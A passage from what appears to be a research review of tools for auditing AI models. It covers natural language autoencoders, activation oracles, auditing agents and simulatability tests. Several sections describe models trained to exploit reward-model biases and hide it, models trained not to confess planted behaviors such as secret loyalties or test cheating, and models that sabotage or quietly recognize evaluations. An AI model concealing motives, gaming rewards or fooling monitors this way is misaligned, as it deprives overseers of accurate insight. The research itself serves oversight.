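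Denamganaï's main experiment comes closest to directly testing the difference between identifying and describing. For each of about 95 conversations, a model wrote a short true account and several rivals that changed one or two of its claims. Other models then tried to pick out the right account. Scores were scaled so that 0 percent matched a model's result with shuffled evidence and 100 percent was a perfect ranking. Readers of the Qwen NLA's descriptions, or of its activations through the reconstructor, scored 58 to 74 percent at telling which conversation an account described. A judge model using the descriptions scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma at telling the true account from its close rivals, compared with 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself.

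The descriptions therefore identified the conversation but were little help in rejecting a false account of it. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent deleted a file by mistake or on purpose needs help rejecting false accounts.

### Do descriptions get worse as reconstruction improves?

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models with Anthropic's recipe and tracked usefulness and accuracy separately. A judge model compared each claim with the source text and counted those that the text contradicted or didn't support. As reconstruction improved, an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.90 for Apertus 8B. Both quantities change during training, so the correlations don't show that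 better reconstruction causes the errors. Anthropic's own published NLAs for four open models did no better on the same test, with 76 to 93 percent of their claims unsupported.

The descriptions were still useful. A judge that read only the descriptions from the published NLAs correctly answered 79 to 86 percent of questions about the source texts and picked the real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

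One of the Qwen descriptions shows how both can be true. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave three made-up names as his real name, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. A reader would still learn from them that the text was giving a person's real name, and could predict fairly well what came next.

Lek and colleagues also checked that the descriptions conveyed more than a general topic. They paired similar texts that had different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to who lent the book. They then compared how probable the judge's right answer was with the matching description and with the other text's description. The gap widened from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 on a logarithmic scale, so by the end the right answer was typically 3 to 11 times as probable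 with the matching description. Most of this increase came from the other description misleading the judge more strongly, though the matching description also became more helpful.

Anthropic found a flat rate of false claims, which is hard to reconcile with these rising rates. The control in the false-start experiment also got worse, so separate work on small open models has now shown a rise, while the flat rate comes from Claude models. Model size may contribute to the difference, and so may the quality of the warm start, since Lek and colleagues used descriptions written by a much smaller model than Claude Opus 4.5. The groups also counted errors differently. Neither result is evidence that reconstruction training makes descriptions more accurate over time.

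An NLA can also become less useful as its reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on tasks such as naming the method behind a mathematical answer or the period in which a book was written. Scores on those two tasks rose during the first 100 training steps, then declined while reconstruction kept improving.

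### A true statement that earns nothing

The problem so far has been that the reward doesn't penalize false claims. Lek and colleagues found that it can also fail to credit true and informative ones, even with a perfect reconstructor.

Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The actual arrow points right, and the verbalizer writes "horizontal". This description is true and rules out half of the possibilities. The reconstructor must then guess a single arrow of length 1. If it guesses an arrow pointing right, its squared error is 0 when the actual arrow points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. If it guesses an arrow pointing up, the error is 2 in both cases. No guess has an average error below 2, which is also the lowest average possible without a description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for writing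 "horizontal".

In general, the lowest average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that the description leaves possible. For "horizontal", right and left cancel out and μ is zero. The description "right or up" also leaves two of the four possibilities, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71.

| Description | Arrows left possible | Lowest average error |
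|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | 0.59 |

Both descriptions are true and equally informative, but the reward favors only the one whose possible activations lie close together. Real activations will rarely cancel out so neatly. Still, an overseer might want to know that a model has a strong opinion about its user, even if the description leaves open whether the opinion is good or bad. If the activations for good and bad opinions pointed in nearly opposite directions, the reward would do little to encourage the verbalizer to mention a strong opinion.

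### Changing the reward

Flow-NLA, which Lek and colleagues designed to remove this blind spot, gives the reconstructor an easier job. It receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation h,

a × h + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1,

and has to remove the noise. The verbalizer earns more reward when its description makes this easier, added up over many noise levels.

In the example with the arrows, suppose the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the noisy copy (divided by a) lands at (0.55, 0.5), almost equally close to right and up. Without a description, the probabilities are about 51 percent for right and 44 percent for up. The description "horizontal" rules out up and raises the probability of right to about 96 percent. The description now makes a large difference, so the verbalizer gets credit.

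Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on the same three models.

| Actor | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text right, ordinary NLA | Questions about the text right, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

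Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful, with fewer unsupported claims and fewer writing defects, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The mathematics explains why the new reward responds to more true information, but not why it would penalize false information. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may still favor unsupported wording, and they leave its effect on confabulation to be tested. The improvement is encouraging, but they relied on automated judges and note that other differences between the runs may have contributed to it. A more direct approach is to reward claims that a judge can verify, as Bazzani and Mossing did in a short final stage of training.

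### Changing the actor

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the actor to provide something reliable to check a description against. It adds small linear classifiers during the actor's training to predict chosen facts from its activations, such as which of 64 common words occurred recently. Training penalizes the actor when the classifiers fail, so it learns to keep those facts easy to read from its activations. Researchers call this *decodability supervision*.

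On the made-up stories, new NLAs trained on the altered actors got the chosen facts right nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. Results were mixed on Pythia-160M, a very small real language model. The words that the NLA claimed were in the text were there 44 to 46 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for an unaltered actor. A separate classifier that read the activations did much better than the NLA. It ranked a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the unaltered actor.

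With the altered actor, that classifier also withstood an attack that defeated the reconstruction score. Dingeto replaced a true word in a description with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction. This removed about 87 percent of the penalty that a random false word would have received, so an overseer who used the reconstruction score as a lie detector would have been easy to fool. The classifier still ranked true words above these false ones 95 percent of the time for the altered actor, but only 51 percent of the time, about chance, for the unaltered one.

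RECAP protects only the facts that someone chose in advance, and the altered actor had no advantage for words outside the list. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, so developers would have to keep using them. The classifiers show what an activation contains, but not what the actor does with it. When Dingeto altered the relevant activations, the model's behavior hardly changed. In Šekrst and Geld's terms, RECAP can verify identifying clauses but doesn't help verify characterizing ones.

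### Why claims about the actor's thinking are harder to check

All the error rates above are for claims about the text the actor was reading. Anyone can check whether a passage names a Korean chronicle by reading the passage, but there is no comparable record for checking a claim that the actor is planning to deceive its user. Lek and colleagues had their judge skip claims about hidden computation.

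Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for claims that can't be checked. That is a sensible precaution, but the true rate for uncheckable claims could be lower. Names and quotations may be harder to get right because the activation barely contains them, whereas it might represent the actor's current plan more strongly. The rate could also be higher, since much of what a verbalizer writes about plans and motives may come from another model's guesses. Nobody has the data to determine whether it is higher or lower.

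Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is least useful when overseers most need it, because for a model suspected of hiding a goal, there is no known answer to check the description against. This overstates the problem somewhat, since researchers had no known answer for the replies in Russian either, and the description still led them to the faulty training data. Šekrst and Geld's own test, editing a claim and steering with the difference, doesn't require a known answer, though the claim must predict a particular behavior. They propose that NLA output list claims that haven't passed such a test in a separate field, marked as hypotheses, so that readers don't take the reconstruction score as support for them.

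Researchers can sometimes find out the truth about the actor's processing. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could tell little about whether it had affected the answer. An overseer checking those descriptions for false statements about the cause would have found none, because they were about other things.

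## How do explainers do when the true cause is known?

Denamganaï could score explanations of the hinted answers because rerunning the model without the hint showed whether the hint had mattered. Researchers can also build a model with a known secret, habit or mechanism, then check whether an explainer finds it.

To make the true cause known, researchers most often fine-tune an ordinary model until it has a *planted behavior*, and they call the result a *model organism*. The training data can be transcripts in which the assistant shows the behavior, or *synthetic documents*, which are invented articles and reports that describe the model as having it.

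The simplest test is the secret-word game that Karvonen and colleagues used to test their oracles. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an auditor model reads one prompt and the actor's reply, then guesses the word. The researchers also give the auditor a tool's output as well as the prompt and reply, and check whether its guesses improve.

Other tests use systems built with a known mechanism. In *FIND* (2023), explainers describe functions that researchers assembled from operations on numbers and text and from small neural modules. The explainer can try inputs and see the outputs, but it can't look inside the function. Researchers can also turn a short program into a neural network, so they know what each part computes.

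### A hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5

During reinforcement learning, a *reward model* often scores each response. The model in training may learn to do whatever the reward model overrates, even if users wouldn't want it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 this motive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of training. Researchers first trained the model on text that included synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor must find the motive behind all the habits, not just a symptom such as the preference for chocolate.

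*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the true cause. People can't repeat such an investigation once they know the answer, so later tests used AI agents as auditors. Those agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the actor, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating documents.

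Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about Marks and colleagues' paper. It could talk to the actor and, depending on the condition, use the NLA, the autoencoder or a search of the training data. It formed and tested hypotheses, then submitted a report on the root cause and the habits that followed from it.

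Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the actor knew of its habits as a documented weakness of reward models, for example by naming the Oxford study. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until Opus agreed with them, and then froze it. They also added a clause crediting evidence from the actor's internals, which an earlier grader had undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it probably helped the NLA more than other tools. Because the researchers tuned the rubric on those 22 reports, Opus's agreement with them there doesn't measure how accurate it was on the rest.

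Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the actor to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help in any condition.

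The NLA also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data, but it didn't help agents that could search only the data from the first stage. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. They even did better than the agents with all the data, which mostly looked in the second stage. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause.

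This is good evidence that an NLA can help, but an overseer who relied on one audit would still miss the motive more than five times in six. The researchers also benefited from earlier work, which had found a feature for reward-model bias at the layer where they trained the NLA. NLAs trained at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned some of the habits but never reward models.

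The NLA's reports may also have come from its own weights rather than from the actor's activations. The researchers started it from a copy of the altered actor, so its weights already contained the story of the Oxford study, and it sometimes named the study even on generic prompts. An auditor who wants to find out what the actor has learned can use the reports whichever source they came from. But they are weaker evidence that the motive was active in a particular activation, and weaker still that the motive caused the actor to add chocolate to a particular recipe. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two sources.

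### Fifty-six models that won't confess

A single planted motive can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They made four models for each behavior by combining two ways of planting it (transcripts or synthetic documents) with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

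The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the actor continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Have the actor write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
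| Choose how the actor's reply begins, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Read summaries of another agent's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steer the actor toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read the actor's internals. The effect of tools that do, such as activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, depended on how the behavior had been trained into the model. On models trained on synthetic documents with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

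Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. In models trained to cheat on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of programming contests, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering models toward honesty hurt the investigation, because the steered models often admitted to misbehavior they didn't engage in and the agent followed these false leads. An explainer that believed such confessions would report them as causes.

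Allowing ten guesses makes the success rate generous. An overseer given the list would still have to work out which guess was right, and the other nine could describe faults the model doesn't have. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but that test used different models, so the rates aren't comparable.

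### What NLAs reveal beyond the text

Many tests of NLA descriptions cover facts that a reader could get from the text. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published tests closer to an auditor's questions, using NLAs for Qwen3-8B.

The first group tests *latent knowledge*, meaning information that a model has picked up but can't or won't report well when asked. The actor read blog posts, excerpts from old books, and English essays by writers from around the world. The researchers removed documents that revealed the answers. Qwen then guessed the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language from either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations. Qwen guessed better from the descriptions with almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

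The descriptions therefore beat a text-only control that used the same model. Earlier verbalizers had failed to do this on simple facts. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model might learn little from the NLA. Some of the descriptions' advantage over the control may also come from the NLA's warm start, in which it learned to describe texts the way Claude Sonnet 4.6 does.

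The second test concerns whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. The researchers gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. As in Denamganaï's experiment, the researchers removed the hint and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. They collected 438 mistakes that the hint had caused and 438 that it had not, matched for difficulty. A judge then tried to tell the two groups apart using the NLA's description of the last square.

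Unlike most tests of NLAs, this one checks a causal claim against a known answer. Scores rose early in training and then stopped improving, and none of the changes made to the method clearly helped. The researchers suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

In the third test, Qwen had to look up a fact or a citation with a broken tool. The researchers kept cases in which it made up the result and didn't admit it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages mentioned "mock license records" or fake audit results. A judge flagged only about 1 percent of descriptions from transcripts in which Qwen invented nothing. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs. A description that mentions fake records is stronger evidence that Qwen represented the content as invented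 than that it meant to deceive.

They also ran a test with secret words. The NLA mentioned the word most often at the start of the assistant's turn, and for six of the words it did better with activations from early layers than from the layer it was trained on. So they built a version that receives activations from 28 layers at once, and it recovered those words more often.

Every score they tracked rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. After that, scores for secret words kept improving for most of training, while those for book periods and mathematical methods declined even as reconstruction improved. The researchers suspect that the NLA drops information useful to an auditor when other information is more helpful for reconstructing the activation.

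The researchers also tried rewarding accuracy directly. For the last 50 training steps, Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9, giving high scores to specific, correct claims. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate and did little harm on other tests, but the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

Using the same kind of reward throughout training worked badly because the NLA avoided errors by saying less. Given an announcement about Korean courses, the ordinary NLA had invented references to Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA with the longer training wrote about an "academic event or presentation announcement" with some Korean or cultural element. Under the scoring rules for the shorter training, claims about the actor's inner state didn't affect the score because the judge couldn't check them, so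 better accuracy about the text doesn't guarantee better accuracy about motives.

### Remembering the published answer

Some explainers describe *circuits*, groups of components in a network that together perform a task. Researchers have published detailed explanations of several circuits, which seem convenient for checking an explainer's answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 against six of these explanations. The agent examined each component with standard tools, proposed what it did, designed new experiments and revised its account. A judge model then matched each account to one of the published descriptions.

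The agent did fairly well, and so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass. But when the researchers asked Claude about one of the circuits, it listed the components and their roles from memory, without any experiments. This circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The judge model also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit.

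The researchers could easily have missed that Claude recognized the task, because it never said so during the analysis, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and made errors in its explanations. Even for circuits it didn't seem to remember, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task. The judge chose from only two to seven published descriptions, so a good guess was more likely to match.

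To find out how much the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results of its experiments with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

The agent's accuracy changed little at lower values of α but dropped substantially once α passed 0.7. If the agent had relied on memory alone, its accuracy should have stayed the same as α rose, so it was using the experiments to some extent. The small change at lower values could mean that it relied partly on memory, or that it could still see the pattern through the noise.

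The answer key also had problems. One published analysis calls a component a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word before the current one. In 150 passages of ordinary text, the component gave the previous token the most attention only 42 percent of the time.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. An explainer that groups components by function should therefore put interchangeable ones together. The experts' groupings scored better than random ones on this check, and the agent's average scores fell between the two. The check tests only the grouping, so a system could group components correctly and still describe their job wrongly.

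### Circuits built from programs

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small networks rather than published circuits. Other researchers had built these networks from short programs and then retrained them to resemble ordinary ones. One network computes the fraction of letters so far that are x, so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component detects each x and another averages the results.

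The agent observes a component, proposes what it does, and tests the proposal by altering the component's activations. If the test fails, the agent tries again, up to three times.

| Model running the agent | Type of component right | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Network's task right | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
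| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column overstate performance because there were only five types, and always naming the most common one would have been right 44 percent of the time. Descriptions in words were much harder. The stronger models usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations, then failed at the testing stage because the experiment didn't fully test the claim or the code crashed.

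Agents could also identify the network's task without explaining its internals. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did. But it tested a cause by intervention in only 15 cases, and in four others it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without ever loading the network. Scoring only whether an agent identified the task would give these inferences the same credit as a tested explanation.

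Success on built networks may not carry over to ordinary ones. On a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, Sonnet described 8 of 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the built networks, got 1 right and 7 wrong. It often mistook a signal that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's drop is large.

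### Planted behaviors can be too easy or too hard to find

Fine-tuning a model on a single habit leaves unusual traces in its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that comparing a model's activations before and after such training can reveal the habit, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A tool that finds a planted habit this way may miss one that developed gradually while the model learned many other things.

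Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the way a quirk is trained into a model affects whether tools can find it. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles and other tools still differed greatly between these models. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal training, and usually much harder when a fresh model had learned them by imitating another model's replies.

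A tool can also fail on a planted behavior because the training that planted it damaged the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined published models that follow a secret rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Some had lost so much general ability that they gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. The researchers retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. One tool, the *logit lens*, lists the words an activation would favor if it came from the last layer. Its results tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most ability.

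Current tools can fail to explain even a conspicuous planted behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognizes a test, but rarely mentions the test in its reasoning. The sign shows whether the model recognized a test on each prompt, information that Anthropic's NLA study of test awareness lacked. On one set of exam questions, the model added the sign 99.7 percent of the time, but only 0.1 percent of the time when its instructions said it was not being evaluated.

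The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model began to reason. The best version of each method typically scored 0.66 for linear classifiers, 0.63 for activation oracles and 0.72 for a relative of the logit lens, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They didn't test NLAs. The sign appeared mostly with exam-like questions rather than suspicious requests, so it covers only part of what an auditor would call test awareness.

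### What a good test needs

The right answer should be absent from the training data of every model involved, including the auditor, the judge and the tool. Choosing an auditor that wasn't trained on the test works only temporarily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper has made the fictional Oxford study public, so later models may recognize it. Researchers can question an auditor about the test before giving it any evidence, but a model that can't state the answer may still be able to guess it. Newly invented behaviors are therefore safer to use.

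A test also needs a baseline in which the same auditor works for the same amount of time without the tool. In the AuditBench results, an activation oracle can look useful compared with plain chat but poor compared with a helper model that writes better prompts. Very simple baselines are worth running too. On one set of questions in the study of the section sign, the first word of the prompt almost perfectly predicted whether the sign would appear, so a tool could have scored well just by detecting that word.

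When a model grades the explanations, people should check its grades on a sample they didn't use to tune it. Khan and colleagues had two people rate 68 descriptions without knowing which model had written them. The automated grades agreed with theirs at 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used two judge models and kept the lower score, so an explanation got full credit only if both judges accepted it.

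Finally, tests should include some models with no planted behavior. All 56 models in AuditBench have one, so success rates on it don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such controls. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their behavior. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate the rate of false alarms, since an auditor that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both of them one time in four.

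## Do explanations help predict what the actor does when the input changes?

Researchers who plant a behavior know its cause, but overseers mostly ask about behavior that nobody planted. Overseers can still test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing what the actor does. For example, the auditor of the bank's loan model could edit a postcode. *Counterfactual simulatability* is the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict what the actor will do on altered inputs. These predictions can be checked against the actor's behavior on those inputs, so nobody has to observe the cause itself.

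In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this test to explanations in ordinary language. In one case, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that it was not. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the related question.

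Chen and colleagues measured an explanation's precision by taking the altered questions to which it implied an answer and calculating how often the model gave that answer. For GPT-4 on yes-or-no factual questions, precision was 81 to 84 percent. As a check, they had a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent. People's ratings of the explanations' plausibility barely correlated with precision (0.01 to 0.02).

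### Subtracting what the predictor could already guess

A good guesser might reach a precision of 80 percent without the explanation, so more recent studies run the test twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a *predictor* sees the original question, the actor's answer and the altered question, and guesses the actor's new answer. It then guesses again with the explanation added. The predictor is usually a model, though Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also used people.

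Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use two formulas:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 percentage points. The predictor could have gained at most 30 points, so the normalized gain is 9/30, or 0.30. A rise from 90 to 93 percent is a third as large but has the same normalized gain. A normalized gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative one means they made the predictions less accurate.

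Mayne and colleagues had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and explain their answers. The altered inputs were mostly other records from the same dataset that differed in one or two facts. Explanations improved predictions for every model. The predictors' average accuracy was 64 to 75 percent without explanations, depending on the actor, and 70 to 82 percent with them. The normalized gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

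For the ten models with published rates, explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer 6 to 15 percent of the time. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men when it could have swerved and killed four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved and killed the men. Gains were lowest on these moral dilemmas, averaging 0.06 compared with 0.43 on diabetes cases, and were negative for some models.

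The scores also depend on the predictor, since a stronger one can predict more without explanations. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65 to 77 percent, a normalized gain of 0.34, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79 to 84 percent, a normalized gain of 0.23.

Part of the gain came from reducing the predictors' tendency to expect changes that didn't happen. When the actor's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20 percent of the time with one. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of the explanations. But a general reminder that small edits often make no difference might have produced some of the same improvement without any information about the actor's reasons.

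### Finding odd behavior and editing the prompt

Medical records and moral dilemmas are tidy material. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied the test to odd behavior in response to real users' prompts. Their system, CHIVE, which they announced in August 2026, works in four steps:

1. The actor replies 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
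2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of the replies to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behavior in a single reply.
3. The investigator edits the prompt and collects 30 new replies. Another model counts how many show the behavior, using the same question. The investigator repeats this with about 10 to 15 different edits.
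4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script with a function, randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, the first parameter, then adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

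Other edits ruled out competing explanations. Removing the rest of the script barely changed the error rate, which was 93 percent, so the surrounding code did not cause the mistake. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma made the mistake 57 percent of the time. It got the range wrong 73 percent of the time even when a comment in the code stated what each parameter did. These results are strong evidence that the names misled Gemma.

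Karvonen and colleagues take their ground truth from measured results rather than the investigator's written explanations, because many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn the results into claims that a particular edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard results in between. With only 30 replies before and after an edit, chance can easily shift a rate by 10 points or more, so the gap between the thresholds makes wrong labels less likely.

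Renaming the parameters shifted the error rate by 83 points, so the claim is true. The false claims are plausible because each comes from an edit the investigator thought worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims that had vague mechanisms, relied on results they couldn't reproduce, or came from edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### Reading activations didn't help

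The researchers then gave predictor models a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answered questions about a chosen stretch of the transcript, an NLA described up to 32 activations per call, and a sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions. The table gives the chance that a predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

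| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three had also worked on NLAs, so they had good reason to test the tools fairly.

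The researchers tried many settings to find one where the tools would help, but none produced a gain. Allowing 2, 5 or 10 tool calls and varying how many activations each call covered changed the score by at most 0.012 in either direction. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, the researchers gave the predictor every NLA description at once. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, on the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma, and on a version of Qwen3-8B that reasoned before answering, where the transcript alone was enough for a score of 0.87.

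The most likely reason is that each claim in this test links a feature of the prompt to a behavior, and the tools' output almost never included that link. The output usually mentioned both the feature and the behavior, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript. A judge model checked the NLA descriptions that the predictor had read for 479 true claims and found a statement that the feature caused the behavior for only 3 of those claims (0.6 percent). Checking the descriptions of every token in the transcripts raised this only to 1.2 percent.

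Weaker clues were more common. The judge found at least one supporting the link for 47 percent of true claims, but also for 30 percent of false claims. Combining these clues with the transcript-only predictions improved the score by only 0.001.

The predictors did use the tools, sometimes with good results. For the randomNum case, Karvonen and colleagues report that an NLA description mentioned a random integer between "min" and "max", which helped the predictor recognize that the names were misleading. In another case, the NLA descriptions pointed to a plausible but wrong cause. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped using it when the investigator changed that value. The predictor that read only the transcript leaned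 toward the right answer. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor with the NLA concluded that the default value didn't matter.

More generally, the tools made predictors more likely to expect no effect. Karvonen and colleagues found that with the NLA, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. When the descriptions didn't mention a cause, the predictor may have taken that as evidence that there was none. Earlier tests of NLAs and oracles had shown that this inference is unreliable.

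### How much the null result covers

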